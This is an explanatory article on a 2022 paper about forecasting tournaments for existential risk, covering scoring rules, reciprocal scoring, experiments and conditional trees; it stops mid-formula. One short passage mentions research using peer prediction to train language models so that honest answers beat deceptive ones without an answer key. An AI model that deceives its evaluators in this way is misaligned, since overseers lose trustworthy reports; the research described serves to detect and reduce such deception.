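# "Improving Judgments of Existential Risk": the 2022 paper by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock

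## The problem the paper set out to solve

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), by Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock, is a plan for forecasting tournaments on threats to human survival. In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for stated events and earn scores for accuracy. An existential risk, or "X-risk" in the paper, is a risk of human extinction or a comparable, irreversible catastrophe. Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, had been studying forecasters since the 1980s. Karger was at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and Atanasov at the firm Pytho.

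Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock posted the paper on SSRN, an online archive of working papers, on January 6, 2022, and revised it on January 18. Another version followed on March 18 as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research center at Oxford. Members of Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organization that recommends charities to its donors, paid for the work. They knew it might fail. According to Founders Pledge's *Re-evaluating Prof. Philip Tetlock's forecasting work on existential risk*, its evaluators had warned in November 2020 that the project would quite likely find no usable tool for forecasting global catastrophes. Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Forecasting Tournament Planning* records a second funder's grant of $275,000 to Tetlock's team in October 2021 to plan a large tournament on distant and hard-to-define events. The Existential Risk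 Persuasion Tournament followed in 2022, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues published its first results in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025).

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue that forecasting tournaments can be useful even for questions nobody can yet settle. Ordinary tournaments use objective metrics, which compare a forecast with what happened. The authors propose adding intersubjective metrics, which compare a forecast with other people's judgments, and they favor reciprocal scoring, which rewards accurate forecasters on separate teams for predicting the other team's median forecast. The feedback arrives in days, and the same method can rate questions, explanations and policies as well as probabilities. They call these scores a silver standard, with real outcomes as the gold standard, and would trust them only where the scores reduce noise, reduce bias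 or help predict things that somebody can check. They argue that even if the gains are small and reach only one to five years ahead, the expected number of lives saved would be massive. That claim is a projection, and they describe their own estimates of benefit as guesswork.

### How a forecasting tournament works

Organizers of a forecasting tournament write questions precise enough that everyone will agree on the answers when the deadlines arrive. Forecasters give a probability for each question and revise it as news comes in. The organizers then compare the probabilities with the outcomes and average over many questions, because a single question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. A forecaster who gave an event a 70 percent chance was not necessarily wrong if it didn't happen.

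The discipline is meant to replace vague forecasting. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, depending on context, and that a pundit whose prediction appears to have failed can always say the event nearly happened or is still to come.

The best-known forecasting contest ran from 2011 to 2015 and was funded by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Five research programs competed on hundreds of questions about topics such as the price of Brent crude and clashes in the East China Sea. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers. Its best methods of combining forecasts put the probability on the right side of 50 percent in 86.2 percent of daily forecasts, and beat the simple average of a control group by 60 percent.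 Tetlock and colleagues estimated that better recruits, a short training course and teamwork each brought an advantage of roughly 10 percent, and that statistical aggregation added another 35 percent.

Each year the project also named the top 2 percent of its forecasters "superforecasters" and put them on separate teams. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that about 70 percent of them kept that status from one year to the next, far more than would be expected by chance.

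Without seeing the outcomes, the organizers could not have known whom to promote or whether the training worked, and the forecasters could not have learned anything.

### Scoring very small probabilities

A scoring rule should make honesty pay. A proper scoring rule is one whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the probability she really believes. Karger and colleagues compare two such rules, writing the score in terms of the probability *f* that a forecaster gave to whatever turned out to be the case:

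Brier score = 2(1 − *f*)²

Logarithmic score = ln *f*

A perfect score is zero on both the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The worst possible Brier score is 2, while the logarithmic score can get worse without limit. Someone who says 50 percent to every yes-or-no question gets a Brier score of 0.5. Kokotajlo calculates that a forecaster who says 80 percent and is right 80 percent of the time scores 0.32, and that one who says 93 percent and is right 93 percent of the time scores about 0.13. The best individual in the second year of the IARPA contest scored 0.14.

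For everyday political questions the choice between the rules matters little. It matters a great deal for catastrophes. Suppose that one occurs, and that forecasters had given it these chances:

| Probability given to the catastrophe | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.9602 | −4.61 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.9996 | −9.21 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.999996 | −13.82 |
| 0 | 2 | −∞ |

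The Brier score barely distinguishes the four. A forecaster who says 50 percent when the true chance is 60 percent loses, on average, about 0.02 points under either the Brier or the logarithmic rule. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000 and she says 1 in 1,000,000, her average loss under the Brier rule is only 0.000002 points, a ten-thousandth of her loss in the first case. Under the logarithmic rule it is about 0.006, nearly a third of her loss in the first case. The Brier score therefore gives her almost no incentive to find out which of the two tiny probabilities is right.

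Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock compare the scoring rules in terms of reputation. A forecaster who calls an event impossible and then sees it happen can recover from the Brier penalty, but never from a logarithmic score of minus infinity. They want careless zeros to be punished that harshly in this domain. They would also have organizers let forecasters name their own cut-offs, such as the number of deaths that has only a 1 percent or 0.1 percent chance of occurring, instead of offering ready-made ranges.

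Some scholars would go further and penalize underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates, since underestimates are so much worse. Karger and colleagues reject this. Both of their scoring rules are proper, and they want policymakers to account for the greater danger of underestimation later, when weighing an honest forecast. If officials ignore any danger below 1 percent, Karger and colleagues would educate the officials. This seems right, because a reader who sees "3 percent" under a skewed rule can't tell how much of it is belief and how much is precaution.

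The logarithmic score still can't be calculated without an outcome, though, and for rare events it takes a great many outcomes to show which forecaster is better. In the example above, the catastrophe fails to happen 999 times in 1,000, and each time, the forecaster who said 1 in 1,000,000 scores a thousandth of a point higher. The rule rewards honesty on average, but over more cases than anyone will live through.

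### What Tetlock had said about long horizons

Tetlock was an unlikely backer of forecasts about 2100, because his own research had supplied much of the evidence against them. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covered about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts. According to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, participants divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government keeping, losing or strengthening its position at the next election. Tetlock then scored calibration, meaning how closely the stated probabilities matched the observed frequencies, and discrimination, meaning how well the forecasts distinguished events that happened from events that did not.

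Accuracy fell less at longer ranges than the book's reputation suggests. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* gives the figures for short-term questions, which looked one or two years ahead, and long-term ones, which mostly looked three to five. Experts' calibration score, where lower is better, was .023 on short-term questions and .026 on long-term ones. The book converts these scores to average gaps between probability and frequency of about 15 and 16 percentage points. Experts' discrimination score fell from .027 to .021, which means their forecasts accounted for roughly 16 percent of the variation in short-term outcomes and 13 percent in long-term ones. Non-experts were slightly better calibrated on the long-term questions.

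These numbers are less discouraging than what Tetlock said ten years later. In *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock 2015), he told his audience that on questions five years out it was very hard for anyone to do appreciably better than a dart-throwing chimpanzee, his usual image for random guessing, and that those who managed it did no better than simple extrapolation. In a passage that Open Philanthropy quotes from *Superforecasting*, published that year, Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that there was no evidence that political or economic forecasters could predict anything ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious", apart from lucky hits. They attributed this to the butterfly effect, by which small disturbances grow until they swamp everything else, and Tetlock added that accuracy in his earlier study had "declined toward chance five years out". He did not conclude that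 probabilities are useless for extreme events, which is closer to the view of the essayist Nassim Taleb.

The Good Judgment Project could not settle the matter because its questions closed too soon. Most of its forecasts looked one to six months ahead, and its evidence stops a little beyond one year. According to the project's unpublished fourth-year report, ordinary forecasters were roughly at chance at about 375 days, while superforecasters were well above it, with little difference between their accuracy at 375 days and at 125. Tetlock said in the master class that superforecasters forecast about as accurately 400 days out as regular forecasters did 80 days out. Kokotajlo, citing the book, gives the comparison as 300 days against 100.

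Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues later revisited some 25-year forecasts from 1988 and 1997 in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They complain that reviewers eager to expose false expertise had exaggerated how badly the experts did. They write that Tetlock's 2005 study did not show that forecasting beyond three or five years is futile, and that it presented no data bearing directly on that controversy.

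Three claims are easily confused here. The first is that forecasts become less accurate as the time horizon lengthens. There is decent evidence for this, and Tetlock has never withdrawn the claim. The second is that accuracy falls all the way to chance, which the 2005 figures do not show at five years and could not show at twenty. People who quote the comparison between experts and a dart-throwing chimpanzee also tend to forget that beating chance is easier than beating extrapolation. The third is that nobody can measure long-range accuracy in time for it to help. Even if one forecaster could predict events thirty years ahead perfectly, the rest of us would need thirty years to find out who it was.

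Karger and colleagues focus mostly on measuring forecasters' accuracy soon enough to be useful. They largely accept that forecasts become less accurate over longer horizons, and they expect the best performers in their tournaments to be people who update well over short periods rather than visionaries. In an earlier *Foreign Policy* article, excerpted in Farnam Street's *The truth is that prediction is hard, often impossible*, Tetlock and a co-author urged organizations to make numerical long-range forecasts and score them, an effort that might take decades. That approach is poorly suited to a danger that could arrive within those decades.

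### Rigor against relevance

One question in the IARPA contest asked whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. The question was rigorous, since everyone would know the answer by New Year's Day. But Karger and colleagues guess that a naval skirmish there with a few deaths would barely change the long-run risk to human survival, and they put its probability at perhaps 1 to 10 percent.

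The paper opens with a scenario at the other extreme, a war between great powers in the 2030s, fought with biological and nuclear weapons, that kills at least 600 million people. The scenario is clearly relevant, but a forecast of it can be scored only after the deaths it was supposed to prevent. Existing tournaments could cover short-run events that might lead to the war, but this would help only if the events were real precursors and suggested something to do about it.

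Tetlock had described the same problem in 2015, that tournament questions must be small enough to resolve but people care about big ones. His solution then was to group several small questions around each big one. The 2022 paper gives the example of a scenario in which rapid progress in AI causes major dislocation in white-collar work by about 2040. In 2015 experts had nominated three early signs of this scenario, looking for events that would correlate strongly with the outcome and weakly with one another.

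Such a cluster is less noisy than a single question, but the hardest step, choosing the right signs, still depends on experts' hunches. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock admit that they have no objective way to check those choices, and no one yet knows how fast the predictive link between a sign in 2023 and an outcome in 2040 will fade. They therefore propose a portfolio that combines questions that are easy to settle but may not be relevant with questions that are clearly relevant but can't be settled soon. They propose using intersubjective scores to keep forecasters accountable on the second kind.

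### The ten challenges

The paper sorts the work ahead into ten challenges:

1. managing the trade-off between rigor and relevance;
2. finding questions whose answers would be informative about distant risks;
3. getting explanations as well as numbers, since a bare probability persuades few people;
4. turning forecasts into advice on which policies would reduce the risk;
5. recruiting the right mix of generalists and specialists;
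6. keeping them motivated over a long and tedious project;
7. choosing scoring rules and ways of asking for probabilities;
8. training people to handle probabilities below 1 percent;
9. comparing the results with outside benchmarks;
10. avoiding the spread of information that would help someone cause a catastrophe.

The paper's main argument is in Challenges 1 to 4, which correspond to the forecasts, questions, explanations and policies of its subtitle. The authors apply reciprocal scoring to each one separately, and they estimate the total benefit by multiplying the gains they expect from all four. Challenges 5 to 10 concern how to run the forecasting tournaments, and for these the authors mostly offer bets and experiments.

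On recruitment, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock expect superforecasters to predict better than specialists and specialists to devise better sets of warning signs, and they give even odds that mixed teams would beat both. For training, they suggest simulated worlds and drills in consistency, so that nobody rates a war within the next three years as less likely than a war in one of those years. Their outside benchmarks include prediction markets, statistical models and the risk estimates in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). They would collect their own forecasts by polling people rather than through a market, partly because polls have tended to do better on questions that stay open for months or years.

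The tenth challenge, that the research could be misused, becomes serious only if the other nine are met. The authors say it would be reckless to run a contest to predict which pathogens someone could most efficiently edit to cause maximal harm, however good its scoring. They reject both unrestricted research and a veto on any research for which someone can imagine a misuse. Their working rule is to slow down when leading scientists signal danger, as they thought scientists were already doing about engineered pandemics, and otherwise to go ahead at full speed.

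## Scoring forecasters on predicting one another

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, introduced reciprocal scoring before the existential-risk plan appeared. A tournament that uses it runs like this:

1. Organizers recruit forecasters with strong records and split them at random into teams that can't communicate with each other.
2. Every team gets the same question, such as how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and members share their research within the team.
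3. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast.
4. The organizers work out the medians and pay each forecaster more the smaller the squared difference between her number and the other team's median.

They use the median so that a few extreme answers can't distort the target. No step requires knowing how many people pandemics will kill. They hope that forecasters trying to predict what careful people will conclude can do no better than to study the question carefully themselves.

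In the simplest application that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose, called "shadowing", they would pair every question that stays open for years with a question about the other team's answer. A team might forecast the chance that AI causes major dislocation in white-collar work by 2040, and also the other team's median forecast. The shadow question resolves within days. Organizers would also shadow short-range warning signs, and could later check whether people who predict the other team well also predict events well. The authors expect teams to object that they are answering the same question twice. They reply that shadowing prepares teams for judgments with no objective answer, such as which explanation or policy is best. If shadowing and clusters of warning signs together improve accuracy by 10 percent, a threshold they admit is arbitrary, they will count it as a first success.

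A forecaster could also do well on shadow questions by learning how the other team thinks without learning anything about the world. Most of the theory behind reciprocal scoring is meant to rule this out.

### Older ways of paying for agreement

The idea goes back to John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 criticized investors by comparing the stock market to a newspaper contest. Readers pick the prettiest faces from a page of photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. A sensible entrant ignores her own taste and guesses what everyone else will guess.

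*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 later schemes. The simplest, output agreement, pays people when their answers match. Its inventors used it in an online game for labeling pictures. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx is more likely to match her partner if she types just "lynx", because her partner probably doesn't know the species. Proxy scoring compares each forecast with a combined forecast, such as the crowd's average, which is usually more accurate than any one member's. Lehmann describes reciprocal scoring as output agreement in groups, and says it has some of the advantages of proxy scoring because a median also pools many people's knowledge.

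Peer prediction rewards people for reports that help predict other people's reports. The original version requires the organizer to know what everyone believed before they received any information. Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, avoids this by asking each person to answer a question and to guess how many others will give each answer. It rewards answers that prove more common than people predicted. People who hold an opinion tend to think it more widespread than others do, so an honest respondent should expect the crowd to underestimate how common her answer is. The method is hard to explain to respondents and works only for multiple-choice questions, whereas reciprocal scoring can be explained in one sentence and handles numerical answers.

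### Anna, Bob and Charlie

Karger and colleagues illustrate the main danger with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century. Each can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. They win a large prize if all three give the same answer, and nothing otherwise.

The game has three simple equilibria, meaning outcomes in which nobody gains by changing her answer alone. All three forecasters can say 0, 100 million, or 500 million. The organizer wants them all to say 500 million, but she can't ask for it because she doesn't know that it is the careful answer.

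The paper adds assumptions that rule out the two lazy equilibria. Anna always does the serious work. Bob and Charlie know that at least one player is like this, though they needn't know who. The prize is large enough to justify the effort, and everyone believes that careful research will lead all of them to the same number. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the research. The argument also works for a million players, because a single player like Anna can prevent everyone who gives a lazy answer from winning.

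The proof works only because the prize requires unanimity. In a real tournament, each forecaster aims at the other team's median. If a team of 50 has one Anna and everyone else says 0, the median is 0, and it would still be 0 with 24 Annas. Bob, on the opposing team, then does best by saying 0 too. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock expect the gentler prize to produce more effort in practice, and they may be right, but their proof doesn't cover it. Forecasters would have to believe that around half of the other team is working hard.

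### Why a forecaster might report what she believes

A more general model, which Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock repeat in their appendix, allows any number as a forecast. Let θ be the true answer. A forecaster who spends effort *e* receives a private estimate, θᵢ, which is correct on average and has variance 1/*e*, so more work gives her a better estimate. She then submits a forecast *f*, and her utility is

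−α(*f* − θ)² − π(*f* − *f̄*)² − *C*(*e*)

Here *f̄* is the average of everyone's forecasts and *C*(*e*) is the cost of her effort. The weight α stands for how much she cares about the truth for its own sake, and π for the prize for agreeing with others. Setting the derivative with respect to *f* to zero gives her best forecast:

*f* = [α/(α + π)] × (her estimate of θ) + [π/(α + π)] × (her estimate of *f̄*)

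She has no other information, so her estimate of θ is θᵢ. Suppose everyone else honestly reports their private estimates. The model has infinitely many forecasters, so their errors cancel and *f̄* equals θ. Her estimate of *f̄* is therefore also θᵢ, and she reports θᵢ whatever the weights. The prize also makes her work harder, because her expected loss from error is (α + π)/*e*, so a larger π increases the benefit of effort.

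If forecasters cared nothing about the truth (α = 0), they could all add 100 million to their private estimates and none would gain by stopping. In theory, any positive α breaks this arrangement, because each person wants to add slightly less than the others do. But if π is nine times α, the best response to a crowd that adds 100 million is still to add 90 million. Repeating this reasoning brings the added amount down to zero, but real people may stop long before then.

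### When everyone has read the same report

The model leaves out public information, but existential risk is a small field in which most people have read the same books. Public information is easy to add to the model. The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin analyzed its effect on this kind of game in 2002.

Suppose that pandemics will in fact kill 500 million people and that private estimates average 500 million, but that a famous report says 100 million. Forecasters regard the report as exactly as precise as their own research. Someone who cares only about the truth gives each source half the weight. Someone who wants to match the crowd reasons that she can't see other people's private estimates, but she knows they have all read the report. If the report has precision *q* (one divided by its variance), the equilibrium weight on private research is

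α*e* / [α*e* + (α + π)*q*]

With *e* equal to *q*, the results are:

| Prize for agreement | Weight on private research | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None (π = 0) | 1/2 | 300 million |
| π = α | 1/3 | 233 million |
| π = 9α | 1/11 | 136 million |
| Only the prize matters (α = 0) | 0 | 100 million |

A larger prize makes the forecast worse, and it no longer encourages research. With π at 9α, a little extra private research brings about a third of the benefit it would with no prize, because the forecaster hardly uses what she finds.

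A mistake that both teams share is worse still, because it does damage even if every forecaster reports honestly. If both teams rely on models that underestimate deaths by 200 million, both medians will be 200 million too low. The teams will agree, so everyone will earn the same prize as if the models had been right, and the organizer will see no sign of the error. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions".

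### The safeguards

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock offer remedies for several kinds of bad behavior. A forecaster who thinks the other team is biased may copy its bias, so the authors would recruit superforecasters, whom everyone expects to be accurate. To prevent laziness, they would choose people with reputations to protect, require visible contributions to team discussions, and run contests within teams for the best written reasoning. To prevent collusion, they would hide who is on which team, monitor the discussions, and perhaps use more than two teams or score people against randomly chosen opponents.

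The paper proposes using large teams to deal with private information. A forecaster who finds an important article in an obscure language will be tempted to ignore it if she thinks the other team hasn't seen it. But if each of the 50 people on that team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent.

On these numbers, at least one opponent almost certainly finds the article, but one person would barely move the team's median forecast. On average, five of the 50 would find it. If those five raised their forecasts above everyone else's, the median would move only from the 50th to about the 56th percentile of the team's original forecasts. To move it further, they would have to persuade their teammates, which is why Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also want information to flow freely within teams. The result also depends heavily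 on the assumption that each opponent has a 10 percent chance of finding the article. If the chance were 1 percent, the whole team would miss it 60 percent of the time. Forecasters therefore still have an incentive to leave out an insight that only one specialist would have, which is arguably the kind that a study of existential risk most needs.

### Two experiments

Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions with checkable answers. In early June 2021, they asked people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to forecast ten quantities for June 30, including the price of Brent crude, new COVID-19 deaths in India and the temperature in Central Park. After exclusions, there were 1,284 participants, randomly assigned to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes based on accuracy, using a measure described in the instructions as a Brier score.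 The reciprocal group competed for the same prizes by trying to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The control group entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference.

Participants gave five percentiles for each quantity. The main measure was the squared error of the middle one, and a secondary measure used all five. These are the scores of the median participant in each group, scaled so that lower is better:

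| Group | Middle forecast | All five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring beat the control on both measures. It was statistically indistinguishable from Brier scoring on the main measure (p = 0.40) and did worse on the secondary one (p = 0.03). The worse result may not mean much, because the secondary measure favors narrow ranges, whether or not they are honest. It adds up the squared distance of every percentile from the outcome, so a participant could improve her expected score by giving the same number for all five percentiles. The reciprocal group's typical range was wider than the Brier group's on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two.

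The design is a more serious limitation. Participants were predicting superforecasters rather than each other, which Lehmann considers closer to proxy scoring than to reciprocal scoring. Their instructions said that superforecasters are known to be very accurate, so the best strategy was to be as accurate as possible, while the control group was told to answer as if chatting with friends. In other experiments that Lehmann reviews, merely telling people that honesty pays made their answers more truthful, whatever the real payment rule. The experiment is good evidence that people try harder when someone will judge their forecasts, even if the judging doesn't depend on outcomes. It is weaker evidence about how two teams of equals would predict each other, and it covers less than four weeks.

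For the second experiment, in the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited about two dozen forecasters with excellent records and split them into two teams. The forecasters had two weeks to estimate how many Americans would die of COVID-19 with and without each of 13 policies. Eleven were single measures, such as a federal mask mandate, and two were bundles of measures. Each forecaster earned a bonus for matching the other team's median.

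The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020. But both drew on published models and the news, so some agreement was likely even without good judgment. The pooled median forecast for 2020, with no new policy, was 280,000 deaths, and nearly 379,000 people died. For 2021 the forecasters expected about 110,000 deaths and put only a 5 percent chance on more than 300,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The error for 2020 was about twice the number of lives they expected the best policy bundle to save, which was somewhat more than 40,000.

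Forecasters who misjudge a pandemic's severity may still know which measures work best, so a poor baseline doesn't prove that their policy estimates were wrong. Nobody can check those estimates directly, so Karger and colleagues compared the ranking with later research, which partly agreed with it. Like the forecasters, other studies found little benefit in banning only large gatherings. But the forecasters thought a three-week stay-at-home order was the best single measure, and several later analyses found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order the forecasters considered was stricter than most American orders.

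Nineteen participants completed an anonymous survey afterward. Twelve said they always reported their exact beliefs, and seven said they sometimes deviated from them, by about 15 percent on average. Seven also said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. The tournament website displayed that median, so it worked much like the famous report in the example above.

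### What other tests have found

Lehmann calls the results for reciprocal scoring very promising but concludes that the evidence for this family of methods is "sparse and weak", and doesn't yet recommend using any of them in science, policy or business. Most of the schemes are too complicated for participants to understand, so the incentives can't guide them. Lehmann thinks the methods should be judged against simply asking people for their opinion, which is what organizers would otherwise do when no outcome is available.

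In 2014, Gao and colleagues had online workers play a simple peer prediction game over many rounds. The players soon settled on false reports that paid better than the truth, while people paid a flat fee were more honest. The flat fee had an advantage because honesty took no effort in this game. Rewards help more when research takes work. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee asked people which of two boxes was the right one, and let them draw marbles from it as evidence if they first did an unpaid task. People betting on the true answer did the most tasks. Those betting on other people's answers did fewer, but still more than people paid a flat fee.

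*Improving Low-Probability Judgments* (2025) is the newer test closest to the problem of existential risk. In it, Atanasov and colleagues compared ways of scoring forecasts of unlikely events. Lehmann reports that proxy scoring made forecasts significantly more accurate than simply asking for them, and did about as well as Brier scoring. This is encouraging, although Brier scoring is easy to match when probabilities are very small.

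Agreement may also help organizers identify skilled forecasters sooner. *The forecasting proficiency test*, an essay by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, estimates that it takes about 100 questions to tell skill from luck. In 2023 Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock scored forecasters from two past tournaments on accuracy for questions that had resolved and on closeness to the crowd for those that hadn't. The combined score predicted final accuracy better than past accuracy alone, especially when few questions had resolved. But in one tournament, closeness to the crowd barely predicted accuracy by itself. And because these forecasters had been competing to predict events, the data can't show how they would have behaved if they had been rewarded for agreeing.

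Researchers have also used peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, rewarding answers that help predict other answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) reports that this method favored honest answers over deceptive ones without an answer key. Language models in training may respond to such rewards quite differently from experts who have reputations to protect and friends on the other team.

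### Markets that settle themselves

Karger has since worked on a design that deals with public information more directly. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023), forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of closing. The last forecast then stands in for the truth, because its forecaster has seen all the others.

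Each forecaster earns money for moving the forecast closer to the final one. Suppose the previous forecast was 20 percent, a forecaster says 40 percent, and the market closes at 60 percent. Her score is 0.6 ln(0.4/0.2) + 0.4 ln(0.6/0.8), or about 0.30. Anyone who repeats the previous forecast scores zero. The last few forecasters get a flat fee, since they might otherwise try to mislead the person whose forecast settles the market.

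Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if forecasters are rational, start from the same beliefs and have information that is independent given the true answer. Two people who rely on the same faulty model violate the last condition, so the market does not protect against mistakes they share.

Experiments on simpler self-settling markets are hard to interpret. In a 2020 experiment described by Lehmann, such a market matched an ordinary one at guessing the share of black balls in an urn, but so many participants failed the comprehension check that they may not have noticed the difference between the two markets. In a 2012 experiment with 78 people, self-settling markets did slightly worse than an ordinary market and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions. *Follow the money, not the majority* (Baillon, Tereick and Wang, 2025) proposes another market for events that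 never resolve, based on bets about how many other people will buy. Lehmann reports that in one of their experiments, this kind of market made people no more truthful than simply asking them.

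## Judging questions, explanations and policies

Karger and colleagues give separate formulas for judging questions, explanations and policies. The formula for explanations requires a real outcome, while the other two use only forecasters' estimates.

### Conditional trees

A conditional tree starts with a distant outcome, such as a nuclear war, and works back to events that people can check within a few years. Forecasters estimate the chance of each event and the chance of the distant outcome on every branch. This is hard, so Karger and colleagues would have teams practice on games such as Battleship, where a computer can calculate how efficient their questions were. Each team would then build a tree about a real danger, and a separate team of accurate forecasters would estimate the probabilities under reciprocal scoring.

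The paper's example asks first whether an AI system will score above 70 percent on APPS, a set of programming problems, by 2030. It then asks whether the world economy will be growing by more than 15 percent a year by 2045, and finally whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. A deliberately bad tree begins instead with whether the Boston Red Sox will win the 2030 World Series. The last column of this table combines the paper's other numbers:

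| First event | Chance of fast growth | Catastrophe if growth is fast | Catastrophe if it isn't | Catastrophe overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes the programming test | 45% | 20% | 8% | 13.4% |
| AI fails the test | 10% | 5% | 1% | 1.4% |
| Red Sox win | 15% | 15% | 8% | 9.05% |
| Red Sox don't win | 15% | 15% | 8% | 9.05% |

These numbers are illustrations rather than forecasts, and the two trees imply different total risks. The gap between branches matters more than the totals. The risk is 13.4 percent after one result of the programming test and 1.4 percent after the other, but it is the same whatever the baseball result.

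Karger and colleagues measure this with the Evidence Ratio. If A is the near-term event, A′ its absence and X the distant outcome, then

Evidence Ratio = |mean *p*(X given A) − mean *p*(X given A′)| / (ε + average spread)

The means are taken across forecasters. The average spread is the mean of the standard deviations of the forecasts on the two branches, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A good question should therefore move forecasts far apart between branches and bring forecasters closer together within each branch. The paper gives no spreads for its example. If the standard deviations were 6 points on the first branch and 2 on the second, the average would be 4 and the programming test would score 12/4, or 3. The Red Sox question would score zero regardless of the spreads.

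The ratio leaves out the probability of A, so a team that wanted only to maximize it would fill its tree with dramatic but very unlikely events. In a footnote, Karger and colleagues observe that a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise fears of extinction but has perhaps less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening, so asking about it would teach forecasters almost nothing. They tell teams to look for events that are both plausible and revealing, but they don't change the formula.

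### Testing the trees

The first large trial used a measure without this flaw. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023. The work took place at the Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger is research director. Interviewers asked each person how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and then which events, each at least 10 percent likely, would substantially change that estimate. A separate team turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions. Interviewees whose ideas produced the most valuable questions could win $1,000.

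McCaslin and colleagues scored the questions by value of information, which is the amount a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. They reported it as a share of all her uncertainty about extinction:

Share resolved = 1 − [*P*(A) × *H*(A) + *P*(A′) × *H*(A′)] / *H*

*H* is the forecaster's present uncertainty about extinction, and *H*(A) and *H*(A′) are her uncertainty on the two branches. For a probability *p*, uncertainty is −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which is zero when she is sure and highest at 50 percent. In the 2022 paper's AI tree, the chance of passing the programming test is 50 percent, and learning the result would resolve about 11 percent of the uncertainty. If the chance of passing were only 1 in 100,000 and the probabilities of extinction on the two branches stayed the same, that share would drop to about 0.003 percent, but the Evidence Ratio would still be 3.

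Eight superforecasters rated all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each, and then spent longer on a smaller set. The final comparison was between 13 questions from the interviews and 10 of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 ranked above all 10 popular ones. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). Among later questions, they were on average eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

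The comparison somewhat favored the 13 questions. Most of them had survived a first round of selection, partly by the same eight people, whereas the websites' questions were chosen for popularity and had not been written to predict extinction. The result also depended heavily on one superforecaster's answer to the top-rated question for 2030, which asked whether AI systems would be keeping many people from voting, moving around freely or using their money. That person gave the event a 0.5 percent chance but would have raised the risk of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent if it happened. The question therefore resolved 25 percent of that person's uncertainty, compared with an average of about 0.5 percent for the other seven and 3.55 percent for all eight. Using 0.5 instead of 3.55 percent would reduce the ninefold advantage to roughly sixfold, which is still large.

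It is less clear for whom the questions are informative. McCaslin and colleagues also surveyed 11 experts, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 17 percent on average, compared with 0.25 percent for the superforecasters. The experts' favorite question was whether the world would still lack a safe, human-level AI system in 2070. It resolved almost 15 percent of their uncertainty but only 0.4 percent of the superforecasters'. The experts thought a yes would mean more danger, while the superforecasters thought it would mean slightly less, perhaps because they took it as a sign that nobody had built human-level AI at all. One of the popular website questions, on whether AI would match human intelligence by 2040, was more informative to the experts than three of the five interview questions about the same period.

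The study also tested whether people can predict which questions others will value. In the first round, five colleagues who knew the experts' views well stood in for them. For questions due by 2030, the colleagues' rankings were negatively correlated with the experts' later answers. For later questions, their rankings were moderately accurate. The samples were tiny and nobody paid the stand-ins for accuracy, but the result casts some doubt on a method that would select questions by having teams predict each other's judgments. McCaslin and colleagues paid their survey participants a fixed sum, so the study tested conditional trees but not reciprocal scoring.

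### Explanations that improve forecasts

A good tree may still leave a policymaker with a bare number. Karger and colleagues would therefore run hybrid forecasting-persuasion tournaments, in which teams write explanations for each other and earn credit when readers' forecasts become more accurate. The persuasiveness of an explanation is the average, across its readers, of

(*p* − *y*)² − (*p* + Δ − *y*)²

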